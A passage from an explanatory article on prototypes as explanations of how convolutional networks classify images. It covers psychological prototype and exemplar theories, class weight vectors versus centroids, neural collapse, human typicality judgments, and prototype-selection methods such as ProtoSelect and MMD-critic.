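# Prototypes as explanations of how convolutional networks represent categories

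## What a prototype is and what a convolutional network computes

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to sort images into categories, such as species of bird, by training on many labelled photographs. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the program, and hardly any of them means anything to a person who wants to know why a photograph got the label "clay-colored sparrow". One kind of explanation shows that person a prototype, which is something that stands for the category. A prototype can be an image, a piece of an image, or a point in the space of numbers that the network uses internally.

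Psychologists used the word "prototype" first. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch argued that some members of a category are more typical than others, and that people do not sort things by checking a list of necessary and sufficient features. In 1975 she asked 200 American college students to rate items from 1 to 7 on how good an example of furniture they were. Chair and sofa came first, a love seat tenth, a lamp thirty-first and a telephone sixtieth. Typicality also affects how quickly people categorize things, so they confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an unusual bird is one. Rosch came to define the prototype as the most central member of the category, with the other members at various distances from it.

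Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed a rival account in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky developed it further in the 1980s. According to their exemplar theory, people don't need a stored centre because they compare a new case with many remembered cases and choose the category whose remembered members resemble it most overall. The two theories often predict the same answer, but they differ when a category is spread out or its members form separate clusters. A penguin, for example, is far from the average bird but very close to other penguins, so exemplar theory can explain why people classify it as a bird more easily than a theory with a single centre can. Medin and Schaffer's experimental results favoured exemplars, but Smith and Minda, who taught people categories of dot patterns, found that their participants relied more on prototypes.

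Typicality also differs from membership. People who rate a robin as "birdier" than an ostrich still consider the ostrich fully a bird. So a prototype that captures what is typical of a category can still be a poor guide to where the category ends.

### From a photograph to a score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the clay-colored sparrow as its running example. The paper works with CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species used throughout research on prototypes. The dataset has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *This Looks Like Those*), or about 30 training photographs per species.

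That is very little data for training a deep network, so Chen and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version, ImageNet-1K, has a thousand categories. Some of these networks were ResNets, a design that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced in versions up to 152 layers deep. A combination of several ResNets won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an error of 3.57%.

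The sparrow photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small window, often three positions by three, over this grid. At each stop it multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of learned weights and adds up the products (a dot product), then usually applies a simple non-linear step such as replacing negative results with zero. Each set of weights, called a filter, produces one new grid of numbers, and a layer has many filters. The next layer does the same to these new grids. The notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Differentiability makes training possible because it lets the training procedure calculate how a small change to any weight would change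 the scores.

Some layers move their window two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid. Five halvings reduce each from 224 to 7, so the last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid called the feature map. In a 34-layer ResNet (ResNet-34), each of the map's 49 locations holds a list of 512 numbers called a patch vector. The space of all possible patch vectors is the network's feature space, where two image patches count as similar if their vectors lie close together or point the same way.

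Two steps remain. Average pooling takes the mean of the 49 patch vectors, giving one vector of 512 numbers for the whole photograph. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this to replace the bulky layers that earlier networks had at this point, which tended to overfit (to fit the training images too closely and do worse on new ones). The average has no weights to learn, and it discards position, so it matters less where in the frame the sparrow sits. The final linear layer has one class weight vector for each of the 200 species. The dot product of that vector with the pooled vector, plus a constant, is the species' logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the 200 logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the species with the highest logit is the network's answer.

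Write $h_1, \dots, h_{49}$ for the patch vectors, $w_k$ for the weight vector of class $k$ and $b_k$ for its constant. The logit $z_k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} h_i\right) + b_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}\left(w_k \cdot h_i + b_k\right).$$

The second equality holds because averaging and taking a dot product are both linear, so their order makes no difference. Every location therefore has a local logit for "clay-colored sparrow", and the logit of the photograph is the average of these 49 local logits. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) both build on this identity.

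Averaging local logits can favor a class with weak evidence everywhere over one with strong evidence in a few places. Suppose that five of 49 locations fall on a small sparrow and each has a local logit of 20 for the sparrow class, while the other 44 have zero. The sparrow class averages about 2. Another class with a local logit of 3 at every location, perhaps because its members often appear in front of similar foliage, scores higher.

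Karjauv measured how often evidence gets lost in this way by computing the local logits of five trained ImageNet classifiers. One of them, a ResNet-50, labelled 80.3% of the images correctly, but the correct class ranked first in at least one location overlapping the object in 94.3% of the images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify, the same network labelled 7.2% correctly, but the correct class ranked first somewhere on the grid in 38.9% of the images. Requiring only one such location is a lenient test, since each extra location adds another chance to succeed, and the correct class ranked first at only 33.7% of the locations on the object in the main experiment. Still, the local logits hold information about the object that averaging can obscure.

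### How much of the photograph one patch vector depends on

Dividing the 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid gives each patch vector a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but pixels outside that square can also influence the vector. The set of all input pixels that can influence it is called its receptive field, and in deep networks this is much larger than the square.

The reason is that windows pile up. A number in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A number in the second layer depends on 3 by 3 numbers of the first, whose windows overlap and together span 5 by 5 pixels; a third layer makes it 7 by 7. Each halving of the grid then doubles what every later layer adds. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network whose layers form a single chain:

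$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i ,$$

where $r$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels, $L$ the number of layers, $k_l$ the width of the window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ the number of positions by which the window of layer $i$ moves.

VGG-16, an older network that many prototype studies use, has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, each ending with a step that halves the grid's width and height. Starting from 1 pixel, the blocks widen the image region that a patch vector can depend on by 5, 10, 28, 56 and 112 pixels, for a total of 212. More than half of that comes from the last block. Araujo et al. give widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. The sparrow photograph is only 224 pixels wide, so in ResNet-50 even the patch vector in the corner of the grid can depend on every pixel.

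The pixels in a receptive field do not all influence the patch vector equally. A pixel in the middle reaches it along many paths through the layers, and a pixel at the edge along very few. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that in simplified networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. They also measured a ResNet that labels the pixels of street scenes. Its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with non-negligible influence was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it.

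This makes the dependence narrower, but not local. If the figure of 150 pixels carried over to the sparrow photograph (a rough guess, as the network and the task differ), a patch vector at the bird's head would respond to a region two thirds as wide as the picture and almost five times as wide as the 32-pixel square. Luo and colleagues also computed only how the output reacts to tiny changes in a pixel, so a large change, such as painting over the whole background, could have effects they did not measure. A small square cropped from a photograph and presented as the meaning of a patch vector therefore shows only part of what went into that vector.

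### Five things with one name

The literature on image classification uses "prototype" for at least five different things.

- The centre of a class is the average feature vector of its training images; *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) uses "centroid" and "prototype" interchangeably for it.
- A chosen image is a real photograph that a selection method picks because it characterises its class, which is the sense in the survey by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*.
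- A generated image is an artificial picture whose pixels an optimisation procedure has adjusted until the logit of one class is high.
- A learned part is a vector, standing for something like a sparrow's head, that the network compares with the patch vectors of each new image, as in ProtoPNet, the network of Chen and colleagues.
- A concept shown by several patches is a region of feature space, for instance one that collects a certain shade of blue, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with several pieces of training images at once.

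The class centre is closest to Rosch's central member. A set of several real photographs for one class is closer to exemplar theory, since it can include an atypical bird such as the penguin as well as a typical one such as the robin. Authors also differ in their vocabulary. Boubekki and Clemmensen reserve "prototype" for a vector and use "concept" for the pattern in the training data that the vector represents. "Prototypical networks" are a different method, designed for learning new classes from little data. *CASP* (2026) describes them as representing each class by the mean feature vector of a few labelled examples.

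### Explaining a finished network or building a different one

Some prototypes are post-hoc, meaning that a researcher computes them from a trained network without changing its predictions. Others are built-in, meaning that they are part of the architecture and the network computes its predictions from them. Class centres, chosen images and generated images are usually post-hoc when they serve as explanations. The learned parts of ProtoPNet are built-in.

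Prototypes are usually compared with two post-hoc methods, saliency maps and concept vectors. A saliency map marks the pixels or regions of an image to which a method attributes a prediction. A concept vector is a direction in feature space that corresponds to a concept such as "striped". Bodria and colleagues give the example of using one to test how sensitive the output "zebra" is to stripes.

Chen and colleagues object to post-hoc explanation in general. They argue that saliency maps and generated images do not explain how a network reaches its decisions, whereas the comparisons in ProtoPNet are the computation that produces the score. Ma and colleagues add that nothing in ordinary training makes the examples of a concept cluster together in feature space, so a concept vector computed afterwards may be meaningless. Boubekki and Clemmensen, by contrast, object that a network with built-in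 prototypes has a different architecture from the ordinary classifier it is meant to explain or replace, so what people learn about one may not transfer to the other. Much of this disagreement depends on which network somebody wants to understand, since only post-hoc methods are available for a classifier already in use, while somebody choosing a new one can ask for built-in prototypes.

Both sides are arguing about faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network's computation actually depended on. If the network labels the sparrow correctly because of the dry grass behind it, but the explanation displays the bird's striped head, most people would find the explanation convincing even though it is false. Bodria and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a score between −1 and 1 that measures how closely an explanation's ranking of important features correlates with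 the damage to the network's performance when those features are removed one after another. This test is one way to look for faithfulness in the broader sense, but removing part of an image also makes the image strange, which can itself affect the network's output and make the result harder to interpret.

Building prototypes into the architecture guarantees part of what faithfulness requires, because the network uses the similarity between a patch vector and a learned part to compute the logit. This guarantee applies to the vectors but not to the small square of photograph that a person sees in their place, because each vector can depend on pixels far outside that square.

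## The centre of a class in the network's feature space

The final layer of an ordinary classifier holds one weight vector for each class. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that this vector can count as a built-in prototype, even though nobody designed it as one. A network built around prototypes turns the image into patch vectors, compares every patch vector with every prototype, and combines the comparisons into class scores. An ordinary network averages the patch vectors and then applies the class weights, but the logit would be the same if it applied the weights to each patch vector first and averaged the resulting local logits. It can therefore be read as following the same three steps, with the class weight vector as the prototype, the dot product as the comparison and averaging as the combination. (Class activation maps, which a later section covers, show the local logits as a picture.)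 The equivalence is exact, but it requires a single linear layer straight after the pooling, so it does not hold for AlexNet, an older network with several non-linear layers at that point.

So the weight vector has a prototype's place in the computation. Whether it resembles the members of its class is a separate matter.

### Separating a class and resembling it

In a network with two features and two classes, class A might have three training images with features (3,2), (4,3) and (5,4), and class B three with features (2,3), (3,4) and (4,5). The weight vector (1,−1) separates the classes perfectly because it subtracts the second feature from the first, which gives every A image a score of 1 and every B image a score of −1.

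The centroid of class A is (4,3). The cosine between it and the weight vector is their dot product divided by both lengths. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here it is $1/(\sqrt{2}\cdot 5)$, or about 0.14, so the two vectors are 82 degrees apart. Both classes have plenty of both features, but the weight vector does not reflect this because what the classes share does not help to tell them apart. If A and B were two brown, streaky sparrows, the weight vector would reflect the small difference between them and not their shared color and streaks.

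A score from a dot product also has no upper limit. An image with features (10,0) would score 10, ten times as much as any real member of A, although it lies 6.7 units from A's centroid and every training image of A lies within 1.5 units of it. Distance to a centroid does have a limit, because it cannot fall below zero.

The network's predictions also don't determine how closely a weight vector resembles its class. If class B has the weight vector (−1,1), adding (10,10) to both classes' vectors changes A's from (1,−1) to (11,9) and B's to (9,11). For any image, both logits change by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. But the cosine between A's weight vector and A's centroid rises from 0.14 to 0.999. In practice, training resolves this ambiguity. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, never changes the sum of all the weight vectors, and weight decay (a standard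 penalty on large weights) shrinks that sum towards zero, so the vectors mostly represent differences between classes.

### Weight vectors and centroids for 200 bird species

Boubekki and Clemmensen measured all this on a ResNet-34 trained first on ImageNet and then on CUB-200. They compared the weight vectors with centroids from KMEx, an earlier method that replaces the final layer. KMEx runs k-means on the pooled feature vectors of each class separately. K-means places a chosen number of centres so that the points lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. With one centre per class, it returns the class centroid. KMEx assigns a new photograph the species of the nearest centre.

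They also built two patch-based versions. B4 clusters the patch vectors of the last block of layers, assigns each location of a new photograph to its nearest cluster centre, and picks the species whose clusters occur most often. B234 does the same with combined features from the last three blocks.

| Vectors used as prototypes (CUB-200) | Average cosine with own class | Average cosine with other classes | Test accuracy |
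|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight vectors (original network) | 0.51 | 0.00 | 79.1% |
| One centroid per class | 0.93 | 0.47 | not reported |
| Five centroids per class | 0.87 | 0.45 | 78.6% |
| Patch clusters, last block (B4) | not reported | not reported | 75.2% |
| Patch clusters, last three blocks (B234) | not reported | not reported | 52.8% |

According to the description of the experiments, there are ten prototypes per class for CUB-200 unless the paper specifies otherwise, but the tables of results label the centroid classifier with five. The 78.6% probably comes from five centroids per class, because that label is next to the figure. The rows for B4 and B234 give no number, so those results probably used ten.

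The authors call the alignment of the weight vectors poor. Their cosine of 0.51 with their own class is indeed low next to 0.93, but it is far from chance, because two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. The gap between the cosine with a vector's own class and the cosine with other classes is also about the same for weight vectors (0.51) as for single centroids (0.46). A large cosine with a vector's own class means little without that gap. In a ProtoPNet that Boubekki and Clemmensen trained, the learned parts had a cosine of 0.98 with their own class and 0.97 with everything else. However, ProtoPNet compares vectors by distance, so angles are not a fair test of it.

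They also reduced the feature space for the twenty sparrow species in CUB-200 to a two-dimensional map. The centroids fell inside their species' clusters of photographs, while the weight vectors were scattered and rarely near their own species. Such maps distort distances, but this one is consistent with the cosines.

Replacing the final layer with centroids lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, from 79.1% to 78.6%. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the centroids explain the original network as well as its weight vectors do, because two classifiers can be right equally often on different photographs. These two could in principle disagree on as many as 42% of the test set. The centroid describes where a class's photographs lie in feature space, but the network classifies photographs by multiplying their features by the weight vector. A faithful explanation of the original network therefore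 requires evidence that the centroids and the weight vectors lead to the same decisions.

### Neural collapse

Some of that evidence comes from research that continues training after the network labels every training image correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets and recorded the features at intervals. They found four tendencies, which they named neural collapse.

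The centroid of class $c$ is $\mu_c$, and the average of all the training images is $\mu_G$. The centred centroid, $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$, shows how the class differs from the average image.

- **NC1, variability collapse.** The training images of a class move towards their centroid until the scatter within classes is negligible beside the distances between classes.
- **NC2, equal spacing.** The centred centroids approach equal lengths, and every pair approaches the same angle, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. This is the widest angle that all pairs can have at once. Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, while 200 bird species would end up just over 90 degrees apart.
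- **NC3, self-duality.** Each class weight vector comes to point along the centred centroid of its class.
- **NC4, nearest centre.** The network's choice comes to agree with a much simpler rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest centroid.

Training pulls each class's weight vector and the features of its images together. Each update moves the weight vector towards those features and away from the features of images that the network might confuse with them. It also changes the earlier layers so that an image's features move towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the others. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the pull continues after the network classifies every training image correctly.

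Papyan and colleagues also prove that NC1 and NC2 together imply the other two properties. Their simpler proof uses squared error as the training objective. For fixed features, the best linear classifier is then

$$W = \frac{1}{C} M^\top \Sigma_T^{\dagger},$$

where the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors, the columns of $M$ are the centred centroids, and $\Sigma_T^{\dagger}$ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the features' total covariance, a matrix that records how the features vary together across all images. This last factor is the one that turns weight vectors away from the centroids, because it plays down directions in which the features vary a lot. Under NC1, all variation is variation between classes, so $\Sigma_T = \frac{1}{C}MM^\top$ and the formula reduces to $W = M^{\dagger}$. Under NC2, the centred centroids are so symmetrical that $M^{\dagger}$ is just a multiple of $M^\top$. Each weight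 vector is then $w_c = \alpha m_c$ for one shared constant $\alpha$, which is NC3.

NC4 follows from expanding a squared distance. For an image with features $h$,

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\, m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G) + \|m_c\|^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and NC2 makes the last term the same too. The middle term contains $m_c \cdot (h - \mu_G)$, which is, up to scale, the network's score for the class, so the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest centroid. A second proof gives the same result for the classifier that cross-entropy training approaches when the features are fixed and separable. Neither proof shows why NC1 and NC2 arise.

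### Why a cosine of 0.51 is possible after all this

Boubekki and Clemmensen's ResNet-34 labelled 100% of the CUB-200 training photographs correctly, so it had reached the phase of training in which collapse should occur. But the cosine similarity between its weight vectors and the features of their classes was only 0.51.

Part of the explanation is that the two papers measure different things. NC3 concerns the centred centroid, so *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) measures it by the cosine between $w_c$ and $\mu_c-\mu_G$. Boubekki and Clemmensen took the cosine with the raw features, without subtracting the average image. In the toy case, the average of all six images is (3.5,3.5), so A's centred centroid is (0.5,−0.5). The weight vector (1,−1) has a cosine of exactly 1 with this centred centroid, compared with 0.14 with the raw one.

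The published cosines allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for the birds. If all the centroids are equally long and equally far apart, the figures of 0.93 and 0.47 imply a cosine of about 0.5 between the centroids of two species. A weight vector that pointed exactly along its centred centroid would then have a cosine of about 0.70 with the raw centroid and, because the photographs are scattered, about 0.65 with the photographs themselves. So even with perfect NC3, the figure would fall from 0.93 to about 0.65. The measured figure is lower still, at 0.51, which suggests that the weight vectors are also somewhat out of line with the centred centroids. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the gap is larger, with an estimate of 0.67 and a measured value of 0.48.

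Incomplete collapse is a plausible reason for the rest. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on two image datasets, one of birds and one of celebrity faces, and a language model on two text datasets. The features did not seem to collapse on any of the four datasets within the usual length of training, although the researchers had expected NC1 to explain why retraining the last layer helps with rare kinds of images. Their procedure for the bird dataset is close to the one that produced the 0.51.

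Features also collapse less on harder datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the original measurements by Papyan and colleagues, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 in the hardest ImageNet case. Papyan and colleagues also trained their networks without data augmentation, the common practice of cropping, flipping or recolouring training images, which adds variation within each class.

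Tight clusters do not guarantee aligned weight vectors. In *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), networks trained with a contrastive method (one that directly pulls images of the same class together) had strong collapse within classes, but the linear layer fitted afterwards was not aligned with the features, and the spacing between classes had degraded. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes both NC1 and NC2.

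### New photographs and earlier layers

Neural collapse describes training images, but an explanation usually concerns a new image. Papyan and colleagues also checked the nearest-centre rule on test images, and found that the share on which it disagreed with the network tended towards zero as training went on. This is the most direct support for using class centres to explain an ordinary network's decisions, because it compares the rule's decisions with the network's image by image, not just by overall accuracy.

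New images do not necessarily gather at the centroids, even when the training images do. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A new photograph can be far from every centroid and still be nearest to the centroid of the class the network predicts.

Theoretical work gives conditions under which the training set is a good guide. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that when linear boundaries cleanly separate the classes, a two-stage training procedure leads to approximate NC1 and a small test error. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the gap between a class's scatter in the training data and its scatter in general. The bound shrinks with the square root of the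 number of training images in the class. By that rate alone, the bound for a bird species with 30 photographs would be six to seven times as loose as for an ImageNet class with 1,300, so centroids in CUB-200 deserve less trust than their tight training clusters suggest.

Collapse is also weaker in layers closer to the input. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets and measured the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter at every layer. Once training had begun, the ratio fell from each layer to the next and kept falling as training continued. On CIFAR-10, the ratio in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end. These networks were fully connected, so the numbers may not carry over to convolutional networks. However, *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse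 in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also describes a progressive decrease across layers as an established finding for trained networks.

The bird results are similar. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 52.8% when Boubekki and Clemmensen added features from earlier blocks to their patch clusters, presumably because images of different species lie closer together in those features. A class centre is therefore most useful near the output, where the network has also discarded the most detail about individual photographs. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this loss of variety causes learned prototype parts to duplicate one another.

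### Distance to the centre and human judgments of typicality

If a centroid resembles Rosch's central member, images near it should look typical to people. *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) tested this with eight everyday categories, including bananas, pillows and teapots. Thirty participants rated 16 new images per category from 1 to 7 for how well each fitted their idea of the category. The researchers computed the rank correlation between the average ratings and the scores of three convolutional networks, none of which had been trained on typicality ratings.

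The correlation averaged 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. The correlation between two random halves of the participants was 0.92, which is roughly the best any model could achieve. A classifier with older, hand-designed image features reached 0.28, so the result does not come simply from training on many labelled images.

Lake and colleagues computed these scores from the class weight vectors, which they assumed to be stored prototypes. They then tested centroids by averaging the network's activations over 1,300 training images for each category and ranking the new images by their cosine with that average. In the top layer the correlation was again 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet, and it fell steadily towards the earlier layers. Weight vectors and centroids therefore predicted the ratings equally well, so typicality ratings of this kind cannot show which is the better prototype.

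The averages hide large differences between categories. OverFeat's correlation was 0.82 for bananas but 0.38 for teapots, and GoogLeNet's was only 0.07 for teapots. With 16 images per category, any single correlation is imprecise. People preferred a clean yellow banana, while OverFeat rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the images with an ideal, which may differ from the average of the bananas they have seen. A centroid cannot represent an ideal that is rare in the training data.

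A later study set the centroid against its rivals directly. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 to 33 people saw five images of a category and picked the most and the least typical. They kept 785 categories and took features from five vision transformers, a newer kind of network that does not rely on convolution. On each set of features they fitted three models of a category:

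- a prototype model, in which an image is more typical the closer it lies to the class mean;
- an exemplar model, in which it is more typical the more class members lie near it;
- a linear boundary, in which it is more typical the further it lies along a weighted direction, as with the logit of an ordinary network.

The prototype model on features from an ImageNet classifier did best, predicting both picks correctly for 15.3% of the choices, compared with 5% for guessing and 32.75% for predictions based on other participants' choices. But the prototype model's lead over the other models was not consistently significant. The linear boundary classified images much more accurately than the other two models, but did not predict human judgments correspondingly better.

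A linear score rises without limit along the weight vector, so it favours extreme members of a class over central ones. Some theorists accept this as a definition of typicality. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the most typical members of a category are the extreme points along an axis that the network learns for that category. People probably prefer extremes for some categories and averages for others, and a clean yellow banana looks more like an extreme.

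These studies did not examine how collapse affects typicality rankings. If every training image sat exactly on its class centroid, all of them would be equally typical by this measure. Training shrinks the distances used to rank the images, so a network that has trained for longer may give a less meaningful ranking.

### Classes with more than one centre

An exemplar theorist would object that even a good match with average ratings is little evidence of how well a prototype handles unusual members, where a single centre fails. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, criticise the plain class mean for the opposite reason, that it counts atypical images as much as typical ones. Their prototype is the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the typical members only, plus a weight $\omega_j$ for how relevant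 feature $j$ is to the class. The distance from an image to the prototype is $\sum_j |\omega_j|\,|f_j - \mu_j|$, so a feature that does not matter for the class adds little, however far it is from the mean. This gives a sharper centre, but somebody has to decide which images are typical before computing it, and atypical members such as penguins contribute nothing to the prototype for "bird".

A class can contain two separate groups. For example, male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red shoulder patch, and females are brown and streaked. If two males have features (0,8) and (0,10) and two females have (8,0) and (10,0), the class centroid is (4.5,4.5), which is not near either group. If another species has its centroid at (4,5), the nearest-centre rule assigns both males to that species. With separate centroids at (0,9) for the males and (9,0) for the females, the rule classifies all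 four birds correctly.

The original network could not classify this arrangement correctly either. The other species lies on the straight line between the two groups of blackbirds, and if a linear layer scores "blackbird" highest at both ends of a line, it must also do so everywhere in between. Training therefore has to rearrange the features until no other class lies between the groups, which gives ordinary networks some protection against the exemplar theorist's worst case, at least in the last layer. The two groups can still remain separate. If the other species were at (1,1), the weights (1,1) and a suitable threshold would separate it from all four blackbirds, and the nearest-centre rule would also classify every bird correctly. The blackbird centroid would still represent a bird that doesn't exist, so correct classification doesn't prove that a centroid looks like the members of its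 class.

When the groups differ in size, the centroid sits closer to the larger one. Lake and colleagues may have found an example in pillows. People rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, and OverFeat did the reverse, perhaps because its training set contained few bed pillows. A class centre depends on which photographs were collected, and those photographs are not where people get their idea of a pillow.

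Using more centroids per class moves the explanation from prototype theory towards exemplar theory. The KMEx classifier uses five per class, which puts it between the two, though k-means divides a class into five clusters even if the class doesn't have five natural groups. A centroid is a list of numbers, so a person can only look at a photograph whose features are close to it. For the blackbirds, the male at (0,8) and the female at (8,0) are equally close to the centre, and showing only one of them would leave out half of the class.

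## Real images chosen to stand for a class

The medoid of a set of images is the member with the smallest total distance to all the others, so unlike a centroid, it is always a real image. Suppose that five images of a class have the values 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 on a single feature. Their mean is 5, a value that none of the images has. The medoid is the image at 3, because its total distance from the other four is 2 + 1 + 6 + 7 = 16, while the totals for the images at 1, 2, 9 and 10 are 20, 17, 22 and 25.

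The medoid is less sensitive than the mean to a single strange image. If the last value were 100 instead of 10, the mean would jump to 23 and the medoid would still be 3. But 3 is an odd choice for a typical member, since it lies at the edge of the larger group, on the side nearest the smaller one. Two prototypes, 2 for the larger group and 9 for the smaller, describe this class much better, because the distances between the images and their nearest prototype then add up to 3 instead of 16. K-medoids, the usual method for finding several medoids, searches for the members that minimize this sum.

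K-medoids has two drawbacks for explaining classes. The user has to choose the number of medoids for each class in advance, and the algorithm handles one class at a time, so it can pick an image that closely resembles members of another class.

### Covering a class with a few examples

ProtoSelect, described by Bien and Tibshirani (2011) in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, avoids both problems. A prototype covers every image within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Bien and Tibshirani choose prototypes to minimise the number of images not covered by a prototype of their own class, plus the number of times a prototype covers an image of another class, plus a small penalty $\lambda$ for each prototype. They usually set $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of training images, so that the size of the set matters only when sets tie on the first two terms combined.

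Finding the exact minimum would take too long for large datasets, so their preferred algorithm is greedy. It starts with no prototypes and computes, for every candidate image $x$ and every class $l$,

$$\text{gain}(x, l) = \Delta\xi - \Delta\eta - \lambda ,$$

where $\Delta\xi$ is the number of images of class $l$ that $x$ would newly cover and $\Delta\eta$ is the number of images of other classes within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. It adds the candidate with the largest gain, recomputes the gains, and stops when none is above zero.

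In the example with five images, add an image of another class at 11 and let $\varepsilon$ be 1.5. The image at 2 covers three members of the first class and has the largest gain, $3 - 0 - 1/6$. The images at 9 and 10 would each cover the two remaining members, but the image at 10 would also cover the one at 11, so the algorithm picks the image at 9. Every member of the first class now has a prototype nearby. The image at 11 gets no prototype, because a prototype there would cover that image but also wrongly cover the one at 10, for a negative gain of $1 - 1 - 1/6$. ProtoSelect can therefore leave out images on the border between classes, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

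Bien and Tibshirani tried the method on 7,291 handwritten digits from American ZIP codes. Their most accurate version kept 3,372 prototypes. Labeling each new digit by its nearest prototype gave an error rate of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% using the nearest of all 7,291 training images. They note that the 2.49% is somewhat optimistic because they picked this version by its test error. The prototypes included 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only seven of the 1,005 ones, because people write ones in much the same way. The first prototype, a one, covered 986 of the ones.

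However, 2,914 of the 3,372 prototypes cover only themselves. They improve accuracy by storing individual digits, but only the first 458 prototypes summarise the data, so a smaller set would give a person a better overview than the set that classifies best.

### Matching the distribution and showing the exceptions

Any small set of typical images leaves something out. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that people should also see what is left out. Their method, MMD-critic, picks prototypes and then "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

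It needs a function $k(x, y)$ for the similarity of two images, which is highest for identical images and falls towards zero as they get further apart. For $m$ prototypes, forming the set $S$, out of $n$ images, the objective is

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term is large when the prototypes resemble many of the images, and the second subtracts the prototypes' resemblance to one another. Maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (the MMD in the name), which here measures how much the distribution of the chosen prototypes differs from that of the whole dataset.

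At each step, the greedy algorithm tries every remaining image and adds the one that gives the highest $J$. With the five images and the similarity $k = e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two images, it first picks the image at 2. Unlike the medoid, this image is in the middle of the larger group, because the images at 9 and 10 are too far away to affect the choice. The image at 1 resembles more of the class than the image at 9 does, but it also resembles the prototype at 2. Adding it would give a $J$ of −0.01, while adding the image at 9 gives 0.26, so the image at 9 becomes the second prototype.

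A classical theorem guarantees that this kind of greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible score, provided that the objective meets certain conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, writes out what these conditions require of the similarity function. For 1,000 images, the similarity between any two different images can be at most roughly a billionth of an image's similarity to itself, so the function must treat almost every pair as unrelated. Weaker conditions may be enough, but until somebody proves that, greedy search is a sensible rule of thumb, without the guarantee, for the similarity functions people would want to use.

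To find criticisms, MMD-critic compares how densely the images and the prototypes surround a point $x$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j).$$

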